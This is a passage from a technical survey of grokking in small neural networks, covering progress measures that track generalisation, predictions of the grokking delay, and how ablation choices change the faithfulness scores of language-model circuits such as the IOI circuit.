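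One prediction of the theory was that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they generalised, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, the networks went back to memorising and lost nearly all their accuracy on the other questions, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy dropped sharply once the dataset shrank below a certain size. That size was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalises both circuits equally. The effect also appeared on other tasks.

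Ungrokking is also a clear case of a circuit that forms and then dissolves. Someone applying the hindsight method to such a run would look for key frequencies in a network that had gone back to memorising, and might find none, even though a complete rotation circuit had existed halfway through training.

The fourth prediction was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 questions, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six clearly settled this way, including one that stopped at 83 per cent. This is weaker support than ungrokking, because the theory would also have allowed every network to end up with one circuit or the other. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for long periods, sometimes millions of epochs, or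 paused at several levels before generalising completely. Varma and colleagues guess that each step up was a more efficient generalising circuit replacing an older one. If so, key frequencies taken from the end of such a run would describe only the last circuit.

The largest gap in the theory is that Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training itself tends to keep weights small, adding to the effect of weight decay. One of the theory's three assumptions is that the generalising circuit develops more slowly, and they don't explain why it does. Even so, the theory correctly predicted that a network would unlearn addition, and roughly when, which is stronger support than fitting a curve to existing results.

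### Whether the jump is an artefact of the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raise a different doubt about sudden improvements. They argue that when large language models seem to acquire abilities abruptly as they get bigger, the abruptness often comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right improves steadily from 50 to 95 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 77 per cent. Accuracy on whole answers then appears to jump, even though a score that gives credit for each digit would rise steadily.

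The objection partly applies to grokking. An answer modulo 113 is a single symbol, so errors can't compound across digits. But Varma and colleagues note that accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the two circuits, so a smooth shift in that balance can still make accuracy jump. Restricted and excluded loss support Schaeffer and colleagues to that extent, since they reveal the gradual change underlying a sudden jump in accuracy.

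Although a threshold can create a sudden jump in a score, this jump also appears in the held-out loss, a smoother measure that stays flat for thousands of epochs and then drops suddenly. Nanda and colleagues found abrupt drops even where memorisation could play no part, by training a transformer on an endless supply of fresh five-digit additions so that it almost never saw the same question twice. The loss for each digit of the answer still fell abruptly, each at a different time. One drop overlapped with another, so averaging the loss over all the digits hid it.

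Some jumps in language model performance also remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, a measure of squared error in the probabilities. Performance still rose sharply only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks that differed only in their random seed on an addition task. The networks formed separate clusters of success and failure, even under a continuous score. There is also some dispute over how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would fall below their threshold for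 emergence.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that performance curves can't settle whether a network has acquired a new capability, and that researchers have to look at what changed inside it. That seems right for grokking, but a smooth internal measure isn't necessarily informative. The sum of squared weights also changes smoothly during circuit formation, and it would look much the same if the network were building a different efficient circuit. Excluded loss is more useful because it is based on a mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had already tested by ablation.

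### Generalising while the training loss stays flat or rises

In the main run, the training loss is close to zero before the circuit starts to form. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a network can learn to generalise while its training loss is level but still well above zero. The loss can be above zero even when the network answers every training question correctly, because it also depends on how confident the network is in those answers.

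They first trained 20 attention-free networks, each with one hidden layer, to add modulo 31, using 80 per cent of the addition table. Before the runs began, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that period, every network got all its training questions right, and its training loss stayed near 1.5 (guessing would give 3.4), varying by less than 8 per cent. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent.

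Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used two internal measures. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in the neurons' activations that depends only on *a* + *b*. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and even an ideal network of a closely related type would reach only 0.4. For the second, a refit, they froze the neurons at each checkpoint, fitted a new output layer to the training questions and tested it on the held-out ones. The refitted layer passed 90 per cent accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, at least 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The neurons could therefore support generalisation before the network's own output layer used them well.

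Unlike restricted loss, neither measure requires key frequencies from the finished network. But the Fourier fraction relies on the assumption that the right features depend on *a* + *b*, and it uses the activations on every question. The refit needs only the training data, plus held-out answers to score it.

They then studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, with nearly the same layout as the one Nanda and colleagues used. In all ten runs, the network generalised while its training loss was rising, typically by about a third. The same was true for held-out questions whose reverse was also held out, such as 100 + 50 and 50 + 100, so the network couldn't have copied the answer from the reversed question.

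The rise in training loss depended on the set-up. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan multiplied the logits by a trainable factor that slowly shrank during training, which made the network less confident. Without that factor, the training loss fell by 7 to 10 per cent while the network generalised. Their training method also moves the weights by a fixed distance at each update, however small the gradient, so a flat loss doesn't slow the weights down as it might under other methods. They proved that networks with one hidden layer can learn on a plateau, but only from specially constructed starting weights, and did not show that ordinary training reaches such a state.

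These results don't overturn the three phases. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not compute excluded loss or try to locate the phases in their own runs. One of their findings also fits the cleanup phase well. When they kept only the eight strongest frequencies in the transformer's logits, chosen using only the training data, the filtered network reached 50 per cent held-out accuracy about 700 updates before the full one. They conclude that the filter removes memorised terms, which is how Nanda and colleagues explain the gap between restricted and held-out loss.

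The results make it harder to treat the phases as a fixed timetable. The circuit can form without a near-zero training loss, and the training loss can rise while the network gets better at unseen questions. Generalisation also does not always last. In ten runs with two-layer transformers, the networks began to get training questions wrong again 1,400 to 5,700 updates after first reaching 99 per cent held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy then slipped too, and six of the ten finished below 99 per cent. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prevented the training errors in three exploratory runs by lowering the learning rate after the network had generalised, but they have no explanation for why the second layer makes the difference.

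## Tracking training without knowing the circuit

Restricted and excluded loss work only for a network that someone has reverse-engineered, which nobody has done for most networks. Several groups have therefore proposed quantities that can be computed during training without knowing which algorithm the network is learning.

### How precisely the weights must be set

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same outputs. The coefficient is defined using all the weight settings near a trained network's own whose loss is within a small amount ε of the network's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to εᶜ (ignoring a logarithmic factor), and the exponent *c* is the local learning coefficient.

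Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss rises with the square of the error in each. The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the coefficient is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is ½. Each weight that must be set precisely adds ½, a weight that can vary freely adds nothing, and there are cases in between.

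Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Researchers estimate the coefficient by nudging the weights at random, pulling them back towards their trained values, and recording how much the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on the size of the nudges and the strength of the pull, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

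Memorising answers should require more precisely set weights than computing them by rotation. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob tested this on small networks in a 2023 hackathon project. Networks that had learned modular addition had lower learning coefficients than networks that had memorised random tables. A falling coefficient during training is therefore a sign that a simpler solution is taking over, but it doesn't identify the solution, because any two algorithms that need equally precise weights have the same coefficient.

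### Neurons that are informative only together

In 2024, Kenzo Clauw, Sebastiano Stramaglia and Daniele Marinazzo used information theory to study how groups of neurons behave during grokking. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if they carry information jointly that none of them carries alone. One standard score for this is the O-information,

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big],$$

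where *H* is entropy (uncertainty in bits), *X* is the whole group of *n* neurons, and *X*₋ⱼ is the group without neuron *j*. Three identical copies of a coin flip score +1, which indicates redundancy. Two independent coin flips and a third bit that records whether they match score −1, which indicates synergy, since any two of the three look unrelated.

Clauw and his co-authors reported distinct phases of training before grokking. They said these phases make it possible to anticipate grokking, which they attributed to synergy between neurons. Any network that adds should show some synergy, because neither input alone gives any information about the answer. The synergy score does not show how the neurons combine the inputs, and it is hard to estimate for large groups because the number of possible joint activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

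### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* divides a network at its last layer. Everything before that layer is the encoder, which turns a question into a list of numbers called a representation. The last layer is the readout, which turns the representation into logits. The encoder may be improving while the readout still fits only the training questions, and accuracy alone would not reveal this.

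The main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. To compute it, one groups the representations by correct answer and projects them onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means the groups are better separated.

The experiments covered addition modulo 113, composition of permutations, and sparse parity. In every case, critical dimension began to fall before held-out accuracy began to rise. This early fall was roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total for training questions and 5 to 50 per cent for held-out ones. The paper presents this as evidence against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" account of grokking, in which the encoder hardly changes until held-out accuracy jumps. The higher figures contradict that version,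 but an early fall of 5 per cent of the total is close to what it predicts.

For the readout, the paper measures how well the representations align with the correct labels, which indicates how quickly further training of the last layer would improve its answers. Before grokking, this alignment was much better for training questions than for held-out ones. The gap was substantially smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. A third measure, the linear probe, fits a new readout to the current representations, much like Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refit.

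The same measures cast doubt on an example of grokking from *Omnigrok*, in which a network learns to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. To delay generalization, researchers multiply the starting weights by more than four and train on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Early in training, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the encoder was getting worse. Neither these effects nor the delay occurred under standard training. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that the modified setup had damaged the representations and that the late rise in accuracy was not genuine grokking.

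The measures can also distinguish networks that work differently. As multilayer perceptrons and transformers learned the same task, two aspects of their geometry moved in opposite directions, which suggests that they reach separable representations in different ways. Identifying those ways would still require a circuit analysis. Computing the measures on held-out questions also requires the correct answers to those questions.

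### Loops in the embedding

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) used persistent homology to look for loops in the embedding, where each input number is a point in 128-dimensional space. The method connects every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. If the points lie around a ring, neighbours connect first and form a loop, which disappears once the distance is large enough for connections to fill in the middle. A loop's persistence is the gap between the distances at which it appears and disappears. Points scattered at random tend to form only loops with low persistence.

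In two-layer transformers trained to add modulo 197, the persistence of the longest-lived loop stayed around 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. The same pattern appeared with other moduli and in networks without attention.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10 per cent shuffled, the transformers still generalised, and the rank correlation between persistence in the embedding and test accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20 per cent shuffled, they did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation was 0.08. A low correlation is partly automatic when accuracy barely changes. The rise in persistence also weakened as more labels were shuffled, which is more informative because it suggests that long training alone does not produce the loop.

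The loop did not predict grokking. In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did, so persistence in these transformers isn't a progress measure in the sense used here. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first reaches a working solution and then simplifies its representations. In the networks without attention, accuracy and topology changed at about the same time.

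Persistence also cannot show which frequency a network uses. Since 113 is prime, a single wave of any frequency places the 113 numbers at the same 113 positions around a ring, but in a different order. Persistence does not depend on the order, so it is identical for all 56 frequencies. On MNIST, a task with no natural ring, no dominant loop appeared and the changes were gradual.

### Distances between consecutive numbers

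Gu and colleagues object that nobody had proved why weight decay must produce the patterns that earlier measures track. They propose their own theory, developed mainly for a one-layer transformer. In this theory, weight decay spreads the embeddings evenly, which is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The training questions must also be well distributed, because the network can answer a new question only by imitating nearby training questions. A badly chosen training set can therefore keep test accuracy below 100 per cent.

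They consider Fourier-based measures too cumbersome and propose the main embedding difference,

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i) \rVert,$$

where φ(*i*) is the embedding of the number *i*, *p* is the modulus, and φ(*p*) means φ(0). This is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and Gu and colleagues say that it changes in nearly the same way as the test loss.

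MED is easy to compute, but it relies on the assumption that consecutive numbers should end up close together, and nothing in modular addition requires this. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct, so numbers that differ by 2 could just as well be neighbours as numbers that differ by 1.

Suppose the five key frequencies in the running example (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are equally strong in the embedding, and each number's embedding is scaled to length 1. Consecutive numbers are about 1.67 apart, whereas unrelated points in 128 dimensions are typically about 1.41 apart. Learning to rotate would therefore move consecutive numbers further apart relative to the size of the embedding. MED could then fall during training only if weight decay shrank the whole embedding, and a close match between MED and the test loss would be weak evidence of how evenly the numbers were spread.

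### Detecting a late loss of generalisation

A network can also lose its ability to generalise long after it has grokked. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two networks for much longer than usual and saw test accuracy fall while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Varma and colleagues produced ungrokking by shrinking the dataset, whereas here the training data stayed the same. One network was a transformer that learned modular addition. The other learned MNIST from 1,000 images, and its main run had no weight decay.

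To detect the collapse, they used WeightWatcher, a tool written by Martin that needs only the weights. For each layer's weight matrix *W* with *N* rows, it computes the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. In trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues often falls off as a power law. A smaller exponent means more of the matrix's strength lies in a few directions. According to the theory behind the tool, the best value is 2.

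The tool also shuffles the entries of each matrix and recomputes the eigenvalues. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so the eigenvalues should fall within the range random matrix theory predicts. An eigenvalue far above that range is called a correlation trap. Since shuffling keeps every entry, a trap must come from the values themselves, and Prakash and Martin link it to a large shift in the average entry.

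| MNIST network | End of memorisation (about 10⁵ steps) | Peak accuracy (about 10⁶) | After the collapse (about 10⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps in second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps in first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps in second layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The traps appeared at about the time accuracy began to fall, and they also appeared when the modular-addition transformer collapsed. Three other measures were worse at detecting the collapse of the MNIST network. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, tracked grokking but kept rising as accuracy fell, so a rise couldn't distinguish improvement from collapse. The entropy of the weights and a measure based on deleting 10 per cent of the weights didn't clearly mark the collapse either.

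The exponent is harder to use. It dropped below 2 when the MNIST network collapsed, but only after accuracy had fallen significantly. In the modular-addition transformer it rose instead, to 3.1 in one example. Traps don't reliably indicate damage either, because the network with weight decay also developed them but lost very little accuracy. Prakash and Martin describe a collapse to chance, but their MNIST curve falls only to about 50 per cent, and chance for ten digits is 10 per cent.

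The MNIST recipe is also close to the one that *Two Speeds of Learning* identified as spurious. Prakash and Martin used the same number of images and multiplied the starting weights by eight. The collapse on modular addition is better evidence that a network can lose a solution that generalised properly.

### Predicting the delay

Predicting when a network will generalise is harder than finding a measure that changes at the same time as test accuracy. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five two-layer networks to add modulo 97, with identical settings but different random seeds. After memorising the training questions, four took 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps to generalise. The fifth had not generalised after 400,000 steps. No formula that uses only the settings could have predicted these differences.

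Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, claim a calibrated law that also uses a measurement from each run. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If nothing else changed the weights, the sum of their squares, *V*, would shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ per step. Truong and colleagues assume that the network generalises when *V* reaches a threshold *V*⋆, which gives

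$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

Here *T*_mem and *T*_grok are the steps at which training and held-out accuracy first reach 99 per cent, and *V*_mem is the value of *V* at *T*_mem. They need the correction κ because they trained with AdamW, a common method whose other updates partly offset the shrinkage. They measured κ but have not derived it.

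They calibrated the law on ten runs with modulus 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gave κ = 0.252 and *V*⋆ = 2,501. In the main one-layer transformer, *V*_mem was about 11,900, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. They then used the same constants to predict the delay in other runs.

| Runs predicted | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same task and network, other values of η and λ | 26 | 17.7% |
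| Also including networks without attention | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also including other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

The delays in the first group varied by a factor of 41. Repeated runs with the same settings differ by about 20 per cent, so an average error of 17.7 per cent is about as low as anyone could expect. With modulus 53, the error was 67 per cent.

Four of the ten calibration runs used networks without attention, so the second group is a weaker test of transfer between architectures than it appears. All the test runs eventually grokked, so the law predicts the timing of generalisation only for networks that do generalise. Since the ratio of *V*⋆ to *V*_mem was fairly stable for a given type of network, much of the variation in delay probably comes from η and λ alone.

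The amount of training data may be a bigger problem. Manir and Rupa also trained one-layer transformers with AdamW and the same modulus, η and λ as the calibration runs. Their delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, roughly 10 to 25 times what the formula gives for the calibration network. Their transformer was wider, and they trained it on 20 per cent of the table, while Truong and colleagues used 40 per cent. The formula has no separate term for the amount of data, although Power and colleagues found that delays grow quickly as data are removed. With the calibrated κ, the formula would give even the shortest of these delays only if *V*_mem were millions of times larger than *V*⋆.

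Truong and colleagues also tested whether shrinking weights cause the network to generalise. They intervened as soon as a network had memorised the training questions. In three runs they held *V* constant by rescaling the weights after every step, and in three more they switched weight decay off. None of these six runs generalised within 30,000 steps, while all three unmodified runs generalised within about 4,000.

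In another three runs they multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once, which cut *V* by 19 per cent, and then let training continue. According to the formula, these networks should have generalised about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. Three runs are too few to settle whether a smaller *V* is enough to make a network generalise sooner, but the result doesn't support that idea.

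Truong and colleagues' explanation is that the weights also have to change direction. When the unmodified networks generalised, the vector of all their weights had turned about 47 degrees from its direction at memorisation. In the six runs that failed, it turned only about 12 degrees. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 doesn't turn the vector at all. They also found that the vector's direction took about four times as long to settle as its size. *V* may therefore predict the delay because weight decay drives the changes in both size and direction, even if the change in direction is what delays generalisation.

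### Mechanism or correlate

The controls in these papers can rule a measure out, as the late collapse in generalisation did for activation sparsity, but a measure that passes them may still be only a by-product of generalisation. Test accuracy, for example, would pass most of them. It stays low in runs that never grok and in runs with heavily shuffled labels, and it falls when generalisation collapses, but it doesn't show how a network computes its answers.

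Changing a quantity and observing the effect is a stronger test. Truong and colleagues did this for the size of the weights by holding *V* constant, but that constrains every circuit in the network at once. Their result also doesn't apply to all grokking, since the MNIST network that Prakash and Martin trained without weight decay generalised while its weights were growing.

Excluded loss is closer to a measure of mechanism because it tests a specific prediction of the rotation algorithm. Tang and colleagues describe their method as observational and say it summarises geometry without explaining mechanism. Someone could go further by distorting the loop in the embedding while preserving the embedding's overall size, and predicting which questions the network would then get wrong. But that prediction would require knowing how the rest of the network uses the loop, which means reverse-engineering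 the circuit.

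## Scoring a circuit by ablating the rest of the network

An obvious way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour persists. The score depends on how the researcher does the ablation as well as on the circuit, so two people can get very different scores for the same circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. It studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". According to the paper, 26 heads mainly produce this behavior. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and others copy the remaining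 name to the output.

They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full network *M* over many such sentences, and *F*(*C*) the average when every head outside the circuit *C* is ablated. A faithful circuit performs about as well as the network, so this gap should be small:

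$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a mechanism and answers correctly if either copy works. One copy alone performs as well as the network. But if someone ablates that copy in both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails and the network carries on with the other copy. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to respond alike when they lose the same parts. For every set of components *K* within *C*, this gap should be small:

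$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

Minimality requires every component *v* of the circuit to matter. Ablating *v* alone may change nothing if another component can replace it, so the criterion asks only for some set *K* whose removal makes the effect of *v* visible. With that *K*, this gap should be large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

In a circuit that includes both copies of the mechanism, a part of one copy matters only once *K* removes the other.

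### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The full network had a logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which Wang and colleagues report as 87 per cent of the network's performance. A table in their appendix gives the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, or 74 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the reported figure. They left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the network's logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

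The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads barely met the threshold. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set *K* for which the head's effect was at least 1 per cent of the full network's logit difference. The largest effect in their table is about 37 per cent.

The circuit's weak point was completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so *Interpretability in the Wild* tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But building *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible gave a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87 per cent, by coincidence). The sets found this way mixed heads with different roles, which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

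Ablating the three main heads that copy the name lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying it instead. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference. It was more faithful than the larger circuit, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

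*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that, under these formulas, removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. This can happen partly because completeness considers only sets *K* inside the circuit, so removing a component also removes every test that involves it. The paper also shows that a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller circuit that meets all three criteria, so passing the tests doesn't establish that a circuit is the smallest one.

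### Normalised faithfulness

A logit difference of 2.6 means little without knowing what the network scores when everything is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses that value as the zero point:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where *m* is any performance metric, ∅ is the fully ablated network, and 𝔼 is an average over inputs. To take an invented example, suppose the full network scores 3.0, the fully ablated network 0.2 and the circuit 2.6. Faithfulness is then 2.4/2.8, or 86 per cent. If the fully ablated network had scored 1.5, the same circuit would get 1.1/1.5, or 73 per cent.

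The same work defines completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else in place, which should give a normalised score of 0. This is Wang and colleagues' test restricted to the case where *K* is the whole circuit, so it is much easier to pass.

Faithfulness can exceed 100 per cent when the omitted components push against the right answer. Such a score is a discrepancy, just as a score below 100 per cent is. If the invented circuit had scored 3.4, its faithfulness would be 3.2/2.8, or 114 per cent. When Wang and colleagues removed the two opposing heads from their GPT-2 small circuit, the circuit's logit difference rose to 4.07, which is 114 per cent of the full network's.

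For the network that adds modulo 113, the loss can serve as the metric, with the 4.7 from guessing as the zero point. Keeping only the ten directions that feed the logits halves the loss, but the score is still only about 100.000003 per cent because both losses are tiny compared with 4.7. Ablating those ten directions and keeping the rest scores about −11 per cent.

### What to put in place of an activation

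Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. They then re-scored three published circuits with different methods: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit (which fills in argument names in Python documentation), and a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. On the IOI circuit, some reasonable alternatives to the original method gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

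Zero ablation is the simplest method and needs no reference data. It removes everything a component contributes, including the part that is the same for every input. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a component's usual output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation keeps that offset. It removes what varies between the averaged inputs and preserves what they share, so the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to compute. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

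A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies the data used to compute the mean. A reader of a LessWrong post about *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* pointed out that averaging over general web text should remove the cue to output a name just as well as zero ablation does. Miller and his co-authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

An average may also be a value the network never produces. In the modulo-113 network, the points for the 113 numbers lie around a circle at each key frequency, and their average is the centre, where no number lies. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges this kind of objection and the concern that averaging removes variation the network may need. It accepts the compromise because even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, proved much harder to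 pass.

Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input, often a matched one such as the same sentence with different names. Each inserted value is one that the network produces, but it also carries information about the other input. In the sports task, the replacements always came from an athlete in a different sport. They favoured the wrong sport, so the circuit scored 0 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three sports. Miller and colleagues add that the low score doesn't refute the researchers who proposed this circuit, because they wanted to locate where the network recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs.

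Swapping activations between matched inputs can also miss part of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains that the swap has no effect on a component whose activation is the same for both inputs in a pair, even if that activation differs between pairs and the task depends on it.

On the IOI circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole components. Other circuits are far more sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits using replacements from a corrupted prompt, then re-tests some of these circuits with mean ablation. Two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

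### Components, connections and positions

A researcher can ablate nodes (whole components) or edges (the connections between them). Node ablation is easier to implement and takes less compute, but it keeps every connection between the remaining components, including ones the proposed circuit leaves out. Testing a claim that head A feeds head B and not head C therefore requires edge ablation.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much those extra connections can raise accuracy. They extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the selected edges, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component that supplied an edge to the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

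Switching from node to edge ablation does not always make the test harder. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with edge ablation, even though this method keeps less of the network. An omitted edge can carry interference as well as useful information, and a logit difference, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit.

Researchers also have to decide whether the test should take token positions into account. If a circuit uses a head only at the end of the sentence, a faithful test keeps that head's output there and ablates it elsewhere. Ignoring positions is simpler and is reasonable if the claim doesn't mention them. The IOI circuit scored lower when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position than when they followed the circuit's specified positions. With edge ablation at the specified positions, which most closely matched Wang and colleagues' claim, the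 median score was well over 100 per cent. The docstring circuit scored poorly when they enforced its positions, which suggests that its components also matter at other positions.

This choice makes no difference in the one-layer network that adds modulo 113, because no later layer can read what the heads or the MLP compute at positions before the equals sign.

Researchers can either start with a normal input and ablate everything outside the circuit, or start with a corrupted input and restore the circuit's normal activations. The second method used on the docstring circuit restored whole components. Miller and colleagues point out that restored components can send the right signal along edges outside the circuit, whereas ablating all the other edges on a normal input confines the signal to the circuit.

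### Which output to compare, and how to average it

The logit difference suits a task with two plausible answers. It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, but it also doesn't measure the probability of any other answer. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, and a logit difference of 3.56 makes the repeated name about 35 times less likely than the right one. Roughly half of the probability therefore goes to other words, and a circuit could change the probabilities of all those words without affecting its score.

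The probability of the right answer depends on every competing answer, but it barely changes when it is already close to 1. In the modulo-113 network, a tenfold increase in the loss would lower the average probability only from about 0.9999998 to 0.999998.

KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities in full:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the full network gives to answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the circuit's. It is zero only if the two agree on every answer. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of 49 per cent and the circuit gives it 70 per cent, the probability metric records an improvement and KL divergence records an error. KL divergence is therefore the natural choice for testing whether a circuit reproduces the network, mistakes included. It is less useful for studying one narrow choice, because it also counts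 changes to irrelevant words.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the ratio. Suppose, in another invented example, that the full network has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.85/2.05, or 90 per cent. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 80 and 500 per cent, which average to 290 per cent.

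Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before taking the ratio, which keeps the score stable when the full network gives the competing answers nearly equal logits on some prompts. But a circuit can then score well even if its effect is much too strong on some prompts and much too weak on others. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead gives every prompt equal weight, but a few extreme ratios can dominate the result. When Miller and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit, the score rose substantially, and a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

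uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went further and looked for the inputs with the largest KL divergence under resampling. They found ordinary sentences from the original tasks on which the IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full network.

### Why there is no neutral ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that no single one of these methods is the correct one that the others approximate. Their example uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. One of their networks computes what share of the characters so far are the letter *x*. A connection from the input to an attention head carries the position of each character. The network needs this information, but it is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys it, so the connection belongs in the circuit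 under that method, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

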